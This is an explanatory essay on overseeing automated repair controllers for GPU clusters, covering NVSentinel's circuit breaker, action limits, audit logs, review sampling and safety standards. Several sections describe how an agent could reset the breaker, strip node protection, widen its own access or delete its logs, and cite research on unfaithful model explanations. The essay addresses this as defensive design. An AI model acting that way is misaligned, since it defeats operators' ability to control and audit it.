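An engineer who authorises a controller to evict nodes must decide how many it may evict, what it must record and how to check its work. NVIDIA's NVSentinel, open-source software that isolates and repairs faulty GPU nodes in Kubernetes clusters, is a useful example because the company publishes its settings and operating instructions. NVIDIA's *Automate Kubernetes AI Cluster Health with NVSentinel* reports that by March 2026 the software was in use on more than 40,000 GPUs at the company. It also reports that NVSentinel isolates failures in minutes instead of hours, but does not report how often NVSentinel isolates a healthy node.

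### From alarm to repair

NVSentinel handles a faulty node in four stages, which NVIDIA calls detect, quarantine, drain and remediate.

1. Detect: monitors watch the GPUs, the system logs and the cloud provider's maintenance notices.
2. Quarantine: fixed rules decide whether to "cordon" the node, which means marking it unavailable for new work. Jobs already on the node keep running.
3. Drain: the software clears the remaining work off the node. NVIDIA lets operators choose how, and one option gives training jobs time to save a checkpoint before it removes them.
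4. Remediate: the software requests a GPU reset, a reboot or a replacement.

Engineers write the quarantine rules as short logical conditions, and no language model is involved. In an example from NVIDIA's *Fault Quarantine Configuration*, NVSentinel cordons a node if the GPU monitor reports a fatal error, unless someone has labelled the node off-limits.

This order puts the most easily reversed step first. NVIDIA's *Fault Quarantine* explains that NVSentinel automatically returns a node to service once all its health checks recover. Automatic return is convenient after a brief disturbance but risky with an intermittent defect. The GPU that Lei and colleagues rebooted passed every offline test but corrupted training again a month later.

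NVIDIA enables only health monitoring by default, so an operator has to turn on quarantine and repair. She can first use the "dry run" mode described in NVIDIA's *NVSentinel Configuration Documentation* to log each action without carrying it out. Comparing the log with what engineers did in the same cases would reveal bad rules, but it would not reveal an overload, because no node leaves service in a dry run. The mode also doesn't test the circuit breaker, because NVSentinel doesn't create one until it can act.

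### A limit of half the cluster

A circuit breaker stops automatic action after too many repairs in a given time. In the documented example in NVIDIA's *Circuit Breaker*, it trips when NVSentinel has cordoned 50% of the GPU nodes within five minutes. For N nodes and a limit of P per cent, the threshold is

⌈N × P / 100⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. On a cluster of 1,000 nodes, NVSentinel can therefore remove 500 before the breaker stops it.

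Ordinary hardware failures would not come close to that number. At the rate in Kokolis and colleagues' larger cluster, 1,000 nodes average 0.023 failures in five minutes, so the breaker allows about 22,000 times the normal rate. Even a much lower limit would rarely trip by chance if failures were independent.

| Limit on cordons in five minutes | How often 1,000 nodes would reach it by chance |
|---|---|
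| 3 | About once in 20 months |
| 4 | About once in 220 years |
| 5 | About once in 39,000 years |

Real failures aren't always independent. One broken switch at ByteDance could take out 32 machines, and a limit of five would trip long before the controller had isolated them all. An operator who wants the controller to handle a switch failure on its own needs a limit just above 32, which is still a small fraction of 500.

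A percentage limit also allows more removals as a cluster grows. NVIDIA points out that a limit chosen for 100 nodes allows three times as many removals at 300. It therefore added an absolute cap, and the lower of the two limits applies. With limits of 10% and 20 nodes, the breaker trips at 10 nodes on a 100-node cluster and at 20 on a 300-node cluster.

Both settings limit how fast nodes leave service but not the total number out of service. In NVIDIA's example of a 300-node cluster with a cap of five cordons in five minutes, NVSentinel could cordon four nodes in every window and remove the whole cluster in about six hours without tripping the breaker. With the 50% setting on 1,000 nodes, it could cordon 499, wait five minutes, cordon another 499, and then cordon the last two, removing the whole cluster in little more than ten minutes.

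NVIDIA's NVSentinel can also cap the number of nodes it holds out of service at once, but this cap is off by default and doesn't count nodes that people or other programs have removed. Suppose engineers have taken 10% of a serving cluster offline for an upgrade, and NVSentinel holds another 15%, the most its cap allows. If the servers were 80% busy beforehand, the remaining 75% would face a load of 107% of their capacity (0.80/0.75), even though NVSentinel stayed within its limit. To prevent this, an operator has to limit the total number of nodes out of service from all causes.

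Amazon's managed Kubernetes service, EKS, counts unhealthy nodes instead. According to AWS's *Automatically repair nodes in EKS clusters*, automatic repair stops by default when more than 20% of the nodes in a group are unhealthy (on one type of group, only if it has more than five nodes). EKS waits 10 minutes before repairing an accelerator fault and 30 minutes before repairing most others. If one cause made 300 of 1,000 nodes look broken, the count would usually pass 20% before the first repair began. NVSentinel would cordon all 300 if its only limit were 50%. The disadvantage of waiting is that a defective GPU stays in service for ten more minutes, during which it could corrupt a training run.

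EKS operators can also cap the number of simultaneous repairs and choose a response for each error code. AWS's example turns off repair for a GPU memory page fault, which would otherwise trigger a reboot. This makes sense where such faults usually come from the user's code, as most illegal memory accesses did in ByteDance's large jobs.

### After the breaker trips

NVSentinel's breaker never resets itself. While it is tripped, monitoring continues and repairs already under way finish, but NVSentinel stops cordoning nodes and stops returning them to service. If a brief network problem made half the cluster look faulty, those nodes would stay out of service after the network recovered, until an engineer put them back. This is another reason to choose a low limit, because a breaker that trips at five cordons leaves at most a handful of healthy nodes out of service.

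NVIDIA's *Runbook* for a tripped breaker tells engineers to look for an error common to all the nodes, a shared rack, or alarms that switch on and off. They then return the healthy nodes to service by hand, reset the breaker and watch the cluster for 15 to 30 minutes. They must also decide whether to process the alarms that accumulated in the meantime, which may trip the breaker again, or discard them, which could mean missing a real fault.

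NVIDIA intends for only a person to reset the breaker, but its software doesn't enforce this. The breaker's status is a line of text in a Kubernetes settings object. Any program with permission to edit that object can change "TRIPPED" to "CLOSED" and restart the quarantine software, and deleting the object has the same effect. An operator who adds a language-model agent to the cluster should deny the agent write access to the breaker's settings.

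In clusters with one or two GPU nodes, the first cordon trips the breaker at the 50% limit, so these clusters need different settings. NVIDIA recommends disabling the breaker on single-node clusters.

### A closed list of actions

The controller needs a short list of permitted actions as well as a limit on the number of repairs, because a single unrestricted repair could do enormous damage. NVSentinel's repair component, described in NVIDIA's *Janitor*, can do three things to a node: reset its GPUs, reboot it or terminate it so that other software can provide a replacement. Another component, described in NVIDIA's *Fault Remediation*, fills in a fixed template for the chosen action. It sends no request if the recommended action is "none" or "unknown", and it checks for an existing request to avoid repairing the same node twice.

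A GPU reset is the least disruptive of the three. NVIDIA says that a reset takes seconds, while a reboot takes minutes, and that the node's other GPUs keep working.

Operators can also put particular nodes off-limits. NVIDIA's *Janitor Configuration* explains that the cluster's central server then rejects any new repair request for those nodes, whoever sends it and even if it uses a "force" option. But the server identifies the protected nodes by their labels, so a program that can change labels can remove the protection. Requests that the server accepted before the exclusion still run.

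Microsoft says Azure SRE Agent, its language-model agent for operating cloud services, can run any command in Azure's command-line tool that its account's permissions allow. Microsoft's examples include the command that assigns permissions to accounts. If an operator allowed the agent's account to use that command, the agent could widen its own access.

Approval is a separate control. Microsoft's *Run Modes* describes an agent that either proposes each change to Azure infrastructure and waits for approval, or acts immediately and reports afterwards. Microsoft's *What's New in Azure SRE Agent* states that by default the agent changes nothing without explicit human approval, which only administrators can give, according to Microsoft's *User Roles and Permissions*. Once an operator turns approval off for a task, the permissions on the agent's account are the main remaining limit. A repair agent's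 account should therefore be able to perform only a few tested actions.

### Undoing a repair and stopping the controller

An operator can reverse a cordon with a single command but cannot recover a terminated machine or the unsaved work on it. Steps that are normally reversible can also be left partly undone. During a GPU reset, the Janitor switches off other software that uses the GPUs and switches it back on afterwards. NVIDIA warns that if an operator returns to an earlier version of the Janitor during a reset, some of that software stays off until a person restores it.

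Engineers should test each reversal on a spare node, including after an interruption halfway through. They should then run a real job on the node. This test would have exposed the faulty fix that caused Microsoft's second leap-day outage.

NVSentinel finishes the repairs it has begun even after its circuit breaker trips, so the breaker does not work as an emergency stop. Finishing a single reset is sensible, since abandoning it could leave the node half configured. But an engineer may urgently need to cancel hundreds of queued reboots. The Janitor handles one request of each type at a time. If each reboot has to finish before the next begins and takes three minutes, as one did in a test on Akamai's cloud, 500 reboots would take 25 hours, which leaves plenty of time to intervene if someone has a working way to stop them.

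The switch should work whether or not the controller responds to it. NVSentinel keeps its cloud credentials in a separate component, so an engineer could revoke them at the cloud provider. Reboots and terminations through the provider would then fail even if the Janitor kept requesting them. GPU resets run on the node, so they would need a separate block. The controller must also not have permission to restore its credentials.

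The switch also has to work when the cluster's control software is overloaded, as AWS's was in 2011. Staff need to practise using it. In AWS's 2025 outage, engineers did not disable the harmful failover until the morning after the database failed.

### What to record

Limits reduce the damage from a bad repair, but engineers need a record to find out that it was bad. For each repair, an auditor needs the following:

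| Entry | What to store | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Readings and their times, including missing readings | Whether the node looked faulty at that moment |
| Alternatives | Other repairs considered, including waiting | Whether a milder action was available |
| Version | Full rule text, or the model with its instructions and tools | Whether the same decision would recur |
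| Authority | Who approved this type of repair, and which account carried it out | Whether the controller exceeded its permission |
| Change | Exact command, target and previous state | What an engineer would have to undo |
| Result | Later tests of the node and the affected jobs | Whether the repair worked |
| Reversal | Who or what reversed the change, and when | Whether it was a false repair |

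NVSentinel keeps much of this information, but in several places. Its database holds the health alarms, and labels on each node record what cordoned it, when and why. NVSentinel also has an audit log, described in NVIDIA's *Audit Logging*, which is off by default. When enabled, it records each change that the software requests, with the time, the component, the type and address of the request, and the server's response code. An entry might show that the quarantine component made a change at noon and that the server accepted it, but not what evidence led to the change. Operators can log the full content of each request, but NVIDIA advises against this unless it is necessary, because the content may include secrets.

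Some of these records also disappear quickly. NVSentinel clears its notes on a node when the node recovers. By default, it deletes completed repair requests after 14 days and old audit files after 30. If a defect returns after a month, the repair request will be gone and the audit file may be too. Repairs can also destroy evidence. NVSentinel can collect a node's logs first, but this option is off in NVIDIA's example configuration.

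Several NVSentinel entries are easy to misread. The "version" number in each rule refers to the rule's format, so two different rules can both be version 1, and an auditor needs their full text to tell them apart. In a dry run, the database marks a node as "Quarantined" even though nothing happened to it.

NVIDIA's documents explain the label "remediation-succeeded" differently. *Fault Remediation* says it means maintenance was completed, while the *Runbook* for cordoned nodes warns that it only confirms that a repair request was created. The reboot may still have failed. A success rate calculated from this label could be greatly overstated, so a separate test of the node should determine whether the repair worked.

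### Who may write the log

The repair controller should not be able to edit or delete its own log. The log is the main evidence of the controller's mistakes, and the same bug that causes a bad repair could also damage the record of it. A language-model agent told to free disk space might delete old logs without meaning to hide anything, and an intruder who had taken over the controller would have a strong reason to delete them deliberately.

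NVSentinel's components write their audit files to a directory they own on the machine where they run, so a faulty or compromised component could change earlier entries. NVIDIA suggests sending the files to a separate log-collection system, which protects each entry once it has left the machine.

The system that receives a command is a better source of records than the controller that sends it. If a controller asks a cloud provider to reboot a machine, the provider can record the request in a log that the controller can't alter. Microsoft notes that customers can follow its agent's activity in their cloud's own audit logs. Comparing the provider's log with the controller's is useful because a reboot that appears in only one needs an explanation.

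An operator can also make changes to old entries detectable. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint, and even a tiny change to the text gives a different one. If r_i is entry number i, the log stores

h_i = H(h_(i−1), r_i),

so every fingerprint depends on all the entries before it. Altering one old entry changes every later fingerprint. A program that could rewrite the whole log could recalculate them all, so the operator should regularly copy the latest fingerprint to a system the program can't reach.

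### What a model's explanation proves

An auditor can see exactly why a fixed-rule controller acted by applying the stored rule to the stored evidence. A language-model agent will usually write an explanation, but it may leave out what actually determined the agent's choice.

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested whether models disclose what influenced their answers in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models multiple-choice questions, some with a hint about the answer. When the hint changed the model's choice, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Newer models may do better, and answering quiz questions differs from repairing infrastructure. But a repair agent could similarly pick a node because of an old log note saying it was faulty, then justify the choice with a temperature reading.

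The record should keep the data the agent read, the commands it ran and the output it received, separately from its explanation. Auditors can then test the explanation. If the agent says it evicted node 12 because of memory errors, auditors can give it the same case several times without those errors. If it evicts node 12 as often as it did with them, the memory errors were probably not the reason.

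### Reviewing a sample

When a cluster makes dozens of repairs a day, reviewers can't study every one, but they can estimate how often repairs are wrong from a random sample. If they find no errors in a random sample of 300, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%, by the same 3/n rule that applied to Malik's "zero critical incidents". This upper limit rises with each error they find.

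| Errors in 300 repairs | Error rate, 95% upper limit |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1.6% |
| 2 | 2.1% |
| 5 | 3.5% |

This calculation assumes that the reviewers recognise every error. If they catch half, a clean sample shows only that the error rate is below about 2%. The calculation also assumes that the repairs are independent. If 200 of the 300 came from one network failure, they are closer to one test than to 200 separate tests.

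An overall error rate can also hide frequent errors in a dangerous type of repair. If 2% of repairs are terminations, a sample of 300 will contain about six. Even if reviewers find no errors in those six, the true error rate for terminations could be as high as 39%. Reviewers should sample each type separately and examine every repair of the rare, destructive types.

The estimate holds only while conditions stay the same. A new model, a changed rule or a different generation of chips can cause errors that the old sample could not have included. After such a change, the operator should start a new sample rather than rely on the old result.

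Reviewers should also look at cases in which the controller did nothing, since a sample of repairs can't reveal missed faults. Someone also has to test evicted machines, because reviewers can't judge an eviction from the log alone. When ByteDance tested six evicted machines, it found that only two were defective.

### Tired and trusting reviewers

People pay less attention when they see many alerts that are mostly harmless, and this fatigue could affect sampling reviews as well as routine approval. If a tired reviewer caught only 5% of errors, as Anthropic's testers did late in a session, finding no errors in a sample of 300 repairs would be consistent with an error rate of almost 20%. Reviewing ten repairs a day for a month is therefore better than reviewing 300 in two days.

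Automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system over other evidence, can affect a reviewer who isn't tired. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students monitor gauges in a simple flight simulation. Some had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event, those students responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without an aid. When the aid gave wrong advice, they followed it about 65% of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it.

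The participants were students doing a simplified task, and engineers who know a cluster well may be more sceptical. Still, as a precaution, a reviewer can easily look at the evidence and write down her own diagnosis before she sees the controller's decision.

Automation may also erode the skills that reviewers need. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied this risk among doctors in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. At four Polish centres, doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the centres introduced an AI aid and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so something other than the aid may explain part of the fall.

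Cluster engineers could lose practice even faster, because a controller takes over the whole repair instead of assisting with it. But the breaker returns control to them in the hardest cases, when many nodes appear to fail at once and someone has to find the shared cause. Operators can preserve this skill by having engineers diagnose some routine faults by hand and rehearse their response to a tripped breaker a few times a year.

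### Widening and withdrawing autonomy

Microsoft's Azure team appears to use similar controls for its GPU clusters. Iruretagoyena, a software engineer at Microsoft AI, is due to give a talk about them on 15 December 2026. According to the abstract of *Supercomputers and AI Agents for Self-Remediation at Azure High Performance Computing* (Iruretagoyena, 2026), agents now handle routine failures, and human effort stays nearly constant as the number of clusters grows. The abstract lists four safeguards: "closed action sets, evidence grounding, graduated autonomy, escalation asymmetry".

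Microsoft has so far published only the abstract, which doesn't define these terms or give any error rates. Evidence grounding probably means that an agent must support its decision with data from the system. Escalation asymmetry could mean that an agent may always hand a case to a person but can never give itself more authority. NVSentinel's breaker has a similar asymmetry, since the software can stop itself but needs a person to restart it.

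Graduated autonomy means giving a controller more independence as evidence of its reliability accumulates. It should apply to one type of action at a time, because a good record with restarts is no evidence about firmware updates. For evicting a single node, the stages might look like this:

1. The controller logs the evictions it would make, and engineers compare them with their own decisions.
2. It proposes evictions, and an engineer approves or rejects each one.
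3. It evicts nodes by itself in one cluster, up to two an hour, and engineers review every case.
4. It works in all clusters under the normal limits, and engineers review a random sample.

Microsoft advises moving its agent from needing approval to acting autonomously "when you're confident in the pattern". An operator should set a numerical threshold for that confidence before the trial begins, because people tend to relax a standard once they want the result. For example, the operator could require 300 approved evictions with no serious error before letting the controller act alone.

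The operator should also decide in advance how many errors will end the controller's permission to act without prior approval. Suppose the limit is five errors in a reviewed sample of 300. A controller with a true error rate of 0.5% would reach that limit by chance only about 2% of the time, while one with a rate of 3% would reach it about 94% of the time. For repairs that can destroy data, a single error should be enough to end that permission.

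## What is required where lives or missions depend on the hardware?

When a training cluster fails, the operator mostly loses time and money. Engineers set stricter requirements for a computer that controls a chemical plant, an aircraft or a spacecraft. Those requirements depend first on whether the machine can stop safely.

A chemical reactor usually has a safe state. If the pressure rises too far, a safety system closes valves and halts the process, even if this ruins the batch. Lundteigen's (2026) checklist for such systems, in *Functional Safety*, includes whether the outputs stay in the safe state until a reset and whether the system shuts down by itself if a fault lasts longer than the time allowed for repair. A plant like this responds to a fault by stopping automatically, and people can then repair the hardware without hurrying. If the fault disables a safety function while the plant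 keeps running, the operator must provide another protection.

Engineers call a system "fail-safe" if it can stop safely after a fault and "fail-operational" if it has to keep working. An aircraft in flight can't stop, so it has to be fail-operational. In 1989 a DC-10 airliner lost all its normal flight controls over Iowa, and the crew steered by varying engine thrust. *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (Ladkin, 2024) describes how NASA later modified a similar airliner so that pilots could use their usual controls while software translated the commands into engine thrust. In the early 2000s NASA also flew an F-15 fighter with a neural network meant to let the pilot fly normally after the aircraft lost some of its control surfaces.

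### Why spacecraft repair themselves

The practical case for repair without approval is strongest for spacecraft, because a radio signal takes between 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars and almost a day to reach Voyager 1. Most spacecraft respond to a serious fault by entering safe mode, in which they stop scientific work, turn any solar panels towards the Sun, point an antenna at Earth and wait for instructions. They do this automatically, but engineers still diagnose the fault and do most of the repair.

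Waiting works only if nothing urgent is due. NASA's New Horizons probe entered safe mode on 4 July 2015, ten days before it was to fly past Pluto, after its main computer became overloaded. Each exchange with Earth took about nine hours. Engineers restored normal operation by 7 July, but the mission could have lost its main observations if a similar fault had occurred on the day of the flyby.

During some manoeuvres, even a short pause could end the mission. In 2004, the Cassini probe had to fire its engine for 96 minutes to enter orbit around Saturn, and its signals took 84 minutes to reach Earth. If the engine had stopped halfway, the engineers could not have learned of it and replied in time, so they had programmed the craft to restart an interrupted burn by itself.

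Safe mode and Cassini's restart both use responses that engineers wrote in advance. NASA tried something more flexible in May 1999, when a program called Remote Agent took control of the Deep Space 1 probe. One part planned the craft's activities, another carried out the plan, and a third, called Livingstone, diagnosed faults.

1. It used a model of the craft, written by engineers, to predict what the sensors should report after each command.
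2. If the readings differed, it looked for the most probable set of component failures that would explain them. For example, if a valve and two sensors each have a one in 1,000 chance of failing, a stuck valve is 1,000 times as probable as two failed sensors.
3. It then searched for commands that would restore the function the plan needed.

NASA simulated several faults to test Remote Agent. The program reactivated an electronics unit that had stopped working, ignored a sensor that gave false readings, and switched to a way of steering that didn't need a thruster stuck in the off position. Because the faults were simulated, the experiment provides little evidence of how often Remote Agent would have diagnosed real ones correctly.

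The experiment also had a real fault, in Remote Agent itself. On the second day, two parts of the program ended up waiting for each other, and the craft's ion engine kept running after it should have stopped. Engineers on the ground halted the experiment and completed it with a shorter test a few days later. Like the bug that deleted Amazon's DNS records in 2025, this one appeared only when events happened in an unusual order. Two years earlier, researchers had found a bug of the same kind in a different part of the program by using software to check possible orders of events.

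No space agency or company appears to have reported a flight in 2025 or 2026 in which a language model or a learned policy handled fault recovery on board. In an October 2025 test, a neural network turned InnoCube, a small German satellite, to a chosen orientation, but the test did not involve fault recovery.

### How a chip can rewire itself

A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose circuits engineers can change after it leaves the factory. GPUs and TPUs have fixed circuits, so none of the repairs in this part would work on them.

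Many FPGAs build their logic from small lookup tables held in memory. A table for an AND gate with two inputs stores the outputs 0, 0, 0 and 1, so the gate outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. If radiation flips the last bit, the table contains only zeros and the gate always outputs 0. A flipped bit in ordinary data might be overwritten at the next calculation, but the table stays wrong until something rewrites it.

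Engineers often protect such chips with triple modular redundancy, in which three copies of a circuit do the same work and a voter takes the majority result. If each copy works with probability p, the copies fail independently and the voter is perfect, the result is correct with probability

3p² − 2p³.

If three copies of a component vote on each result and each independently has a 90% chance of working, the chance that at least two work is 97.2%. If wear reduces each copy's chance to 40%, the chance that at least two work is only 35.2%, which is worse than using one copy. Voting hides faults without removing them, so a long mission also needs repair. The three copies also use about three times the power of one.

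SMART, a prototype from the University of Central Florida, adjusts the number of copies to the situation and repairs the faulty ones. *Sustainable Modular Adaptive Redundancy Technique Emphasizing Partial Reconfiguration for Reduced Power Consumption* (Al-Haddad, Oreifej and colleagues, 2011) describes its responses, from the mildest to the most drastic.

1. Redundancy: extra copies of the circuit outvote the faulty one. A timer lets the system wait to see whether the fault goes away.
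2. Scrubbing: the software rewrites the damaged part of the chip from a correct stored copy. This fixes a flipped bit but not a worn-out circuit.
3. Spares: the software tries alternative layouts that engineers prepared in advance. Each does the same job while avoiding a particular set of lookup tables, so one of them may avoid the damaged table.
4. Evolution: if no spare works, a genetic algorithm generates new layouts, tests them on the chip, and combines and alters the best ones until it finds one that works around the damage.

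The researchers tested SMART on a program that finds the edges of objects in live video, and introduced both temporary and permanent faults. SMART used 30% less dynamic power (the power a chip uses when its circuits switch) than triple redundancy, which is plausible because running two copies instead of three would save about a third. SMART can also rewrite one part of the chip while the rest keeps working, which shortened repairs by 27.48% compared with reloading the whole chip.

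Fast repair had a much larger effect on availability, the share of time a system works. *An Adaptive Modular Redundancy Technique to Self-Regulate Availability, Area, and Energy Consumption* (Al-Haddad, 2011) simulated harsh conditions and found availability of 36.02% with slow repairs and 98.84% with fast ones. Over a year, the system would be out of service for 234 days with slow repairs and about four with fast ones. In milder conditions, availability reached 99.9998%, or about a minute of downtime a year. These results depend on Al-Haddad's assumed fault and repair rates, which came from public sources.

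The repair software in the prototype ran on an ordinary PC connected to the FPGA by a cable. The team intended to move it to a processor built into the FPGA, where the same radiation could damage both the circuit and the program repairing it. The tests don't show whether the software would keep working there.

Other designs spread the work over several machines. *Researchers Create Self-Healing Computer Systems for Spacecraft* (2008) describes a University of Arizona project in which five FPGA units communicated by radio, as a group of Mars rovers and landers might. A faulty unit first tried to reprogram its circuits and then to use spare ones. If neither worked, another unit took over its critical tasks. If two units failed, the other three shared the work, much as the remaining chips do when a training job shrinks.

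SMART's genetic algorithm might save a satellite that nobody can reach. But it can also leave the satellite running on a circuit that no engineer has seen, which safety standards are meant to prevent.

### What IEC 61508 advises

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic safety systems, and many industries base their own standards on it. It covers functions that prevent harm, such as shutting down a reactor, and assigns each a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4 according to how much risk it has to remove. A function that acts only when needed must fail fewer than one in ten times at SIL 1 and fewer than one in 10,000 times at SIL 4.

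Table A.2 in Part 3 rates software design techniques. IEC (1997), a draft from shortly before the first edition, lists "Artificial intelligence - fault correction" and "Dynamic reconfiguration" on consecutive lines. Dynamic reconfiguration means moving a system's work onto the hardware that still functions. In the table below, R means recommended, HR highly recommended and NR not recommended, while a dash means the standard makes no recommendation either way.

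| Technique (1997 draft) | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence - fault correction | – | NR | NR | NR |
| Dynamic reconfiguration | – | NR | NR | NR |
| Retrying after a fault | R | R | R | HR |
| Graceful degradation | R | R | HR | HR |
| Safety bag | – | R | R | R |

Graceful degradation means giving up less important functions to protect the essential ones. A safety bag is an independent monitor that blocks unsafe actions by the main computer.

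In 2010, the current edition replaced the first edition of 1998 (IEC, 2010). *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, an engineer's post for the chip company Analog Devices, confirms that this edition gives AI the same rating as the draft did. The rating for dynamic reconfiguration also appears unchanged.

The label "not recommended" (NR) discourages an option without banning it. Under the 61508 Association's *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010 (Edition 2)* (2023), a company that chooses an NR option for who assesses its safety software should give its reasons. The standard treats techniques in a similar way. Lundteigen writes that the 2010 edition "does not permit" AI. This is stronger than the table's wording, though it may be close to the truth in practice, since a developer would find it hard to convince an assessor.

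Lundteigen's own explanation for the standard's position starts from four properties that safety software should have.

- A correct specification: the training data largely determines what a learned system does, so there is no complete written specification to check it against.
- Freedom from design faults: engineers can't review a trained network line by line as they would ordinary code.
- Simplicity: safety software has to be simple enough for engineers to verify fully, and the workings of a trained system are hard to follow.
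- Predictable behaviour: a safety function has to do the same thing every time, but a learned system may act unexpectedly in situations its training didn't cover.

These objections apply to language models, though IEC's experts can't have had such models in mind when they drafted the table in 1997. Part 7 of the 2010 edition is also more favourable to AI. According to a passage quoted by Analog Devices, AI could support supervisory actions "in a very efficient way" in systems with several different channels.

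Lundteigen recounts that in the 1980s many engineers opposed programmable controllers in safety systems, because software was harder to understand than wired relays and could hide faults for years. They accepted the controllers after developing methods for checking the code. Engineers may come to accept AI in the same way, but they could read a controller's program, and nobody yet has an equally dependable way to check a large neural network.

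These ratings apply only to software that performs a safety function. An operator can use elastic reconfiguration in a training cluster without considering IEC 61508, because nobody's life depends on the training job. Using the same method in a reactor's shutdown computer would need a written justification at SIL 2 or above.

Railway engineers make a similar distinction. *Railway Applications* describes a planned amendment to their software standard that would add guidance on using AI where safety isn't critical. The amendment would also clarify that the standard's table of techniques is mainly about safety functions and doesn't strictly apply to support tools.

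### How TR 5469 classifies AI

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have tried to describe when AI could be acceptable. Their technical report, TR 5469, gives guidance but no binding requirements. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024) explains that one of the basic difficulties is that if a system keeps learning after its tests, its behaviour gradually moves away from what engineers tested.

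ISO/IEC (2024) classifies AI technology by how a safety system uses it and how well engineers can check it. The examples in this table apply the usage levels to hardware repair.

| Level | How the system uses AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Within the safety system, where it can make decisions automatically | An agent reassigns a ventilator's computers after a fault |
| A2 | Within the safety system, without automatic decisions | A model diagnoses the fault, and fixed rules choose the repair |
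| B1, B2 | Only during development | A model helps engineers write the repair rules |
| C | Outside the safety function, with an indirect effect on it | An agent's repairs change how often the safety function has to act |
| D | Outside the safety function and fully separated from it | An agent repairs the office servers |

The report also divides the technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough to check Class I. Class II needs additional methods that engineers can identify, such as extra testing. For Class III, no known set of methods reduces the risk enough. Different parts of one system can belong to different classes. The ordinary code libraries under a neural network may be in Class I, while the network itself is more likely to be in Class II or III.

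A large language model would probably fall into Class III today, because engineers can't specify all its behaviour or test all its possible commands. In that case, the report offers no accepted way to use it at levels A to C. At level D, the existing standards apply, and this is the only level where the model may keep learning after the system enters service. How well engineers can separate a language-model agent from the safety function therefore matters more than how capable the agent is.

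Ladkin objects to the report's description of an AI system as a model that contains knowledge and a conventional algorithm that queries it, for example to make a prediction. According to the report, the algorithm has to be correct but plays no functional safety role. Ladkin points out that this description doesn't fit an adaptive controller like the one in NASA's F-15, where the neural network was part of the controller and the controller's output was a command to the aircraft rather than a prediction. A wrong command could cause harm immediately, so any protection has to sit between the controller and the parts that carry out its commands.

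The same criticism applies to repair agents, which also issue commands. But Ladkin tests the report's scheme against only one kind of output, predictions, and acknowledges that he hasn't explored others. His argument also has little effect on the usage levels, which depend on what the AI is allowed to do, not on how engineers divide it into model and algorithm.

Lundteigen reported in July 2026 that ISO and IEC were developing TR 5469 into a formal standard, which could set requirements where the technical report only gives guidance.

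### Letting a simple controller overrule a complex one

Engineers who want the benefits of a complex controller usually combine it with a simple one. The complex controller runs the machine in normal conditions. A monitor checks that the machine can still return to a safe state, and the simple controller takes over if the machine is about to lose that ability. Engineers then only have to verify the monitor and the simple controller. TR 5469 covers this approach under methods for switching away from an AI component and for keeping its behaviour within safe limits.

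Suppose a language-model agent decides how much work to give a processor that must never exceed 95°C. The simple controller can cut the power. It should do so when the temperature reaches

L − r × (d + a),

where L is the limit, r is the fastest possible rise in temperature, d is the time between checks and a is the time that cutting the power takes to work. If the temperature can rise by 3°C per second, the monitor checks every second and the cut takes two seconds, the simple controller has to act at 86°C. Below that, the agent can make any mistake it likes without overheating the processor. The price is that the processor can't run between 86°C and 95°C, even when it would be safe.

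The check and the response have to fit within the process safety time, which the 61508 Association's guide defines as the time between a failure and the accident it could cause if the safety function doesn't act. In the example, a processor at 86°C would reach the limit in three seconds, too soon for a person to do the simple controller's job.

The simple controller also has to be independent of the complex one. The Association's guide requires separate memory, processor time and other resources, so that a failure in one can't disable the other. If a developer can't show this independence, all the software counts as safety-related. A language model that shared a server with its monitor could then have to meet the same standard as the monitor, and it probably couldn't.

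NVSentinel's circuit breaker works on a similar principle, but it probably would not qualify as an independent safety function because other programs can reset it. NVIDIA designed it to protect a cluster's capacity, not human lives.

An override is much harder to build when the machine can't stop. Cutting the power is a suitable response to an overheating processor in a data centre, but in an aircraft the simple controller has to be able to fly and land the plane. On a spacecraft, safe mode is the simple controller for most of the journey, but engineers have to plan something else for a manoeuvre like Cassini's. An override also protects only against the dangers it measures, so a temperature monitor would not detect that the agent had moved a hospital's patient records to a faulty disk.

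### When a repair system is high-risk under EU law

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes its strictest duties on AI systems it classes as high-risk. A repair controller for a data centre falls into this class only if it meets several conditions.

First, the controller has to be an AI system. The Act's introduction excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. A controller like NVSentinel, whose rules come from engineers, therefore probably falls outside the Act, while one that uses a learned policy or a language model falls within it.

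Second, it has to be intended for use as a safety component in running critical infrastructure. Annex III of the Act lists critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Digital infrastructure here includes cloud services and commercial data centres, but may not include a company's private training cluster.

The term "safety component" excludes most hardware repair. The Act's introduction describes safety components as systems that directly protect the infrastructure, or people and property, but aren't needed for the infrastructure to function, such as a system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre. An agent that decides when to cut the power to overheating batteries is therefore probably high-risk, while one that evicts faulty GPUs to keep a training job going probably isn't.

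The difficult cases lie between these two. For example, an agent that repairs the servers handling emergency calls keeps a service running, which suggests that it isn't a safety component. But the Act's 2024 definition also covers a component whose failure endangers people's health or safety, and a wrong repair could delay an ambulance, so a cautious provider would treat this agent as high-risk.

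The Act also exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that only do a narrow procedural or preparatory task. An agent that sorts logs for an engineer might qualify, but one that carries out repairs probably would not.

### Does Article 14 require approval of each repair?

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for faults, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to halt the system in a safe state, using a stop button or something similar. The Act also explicitly requires providers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias.

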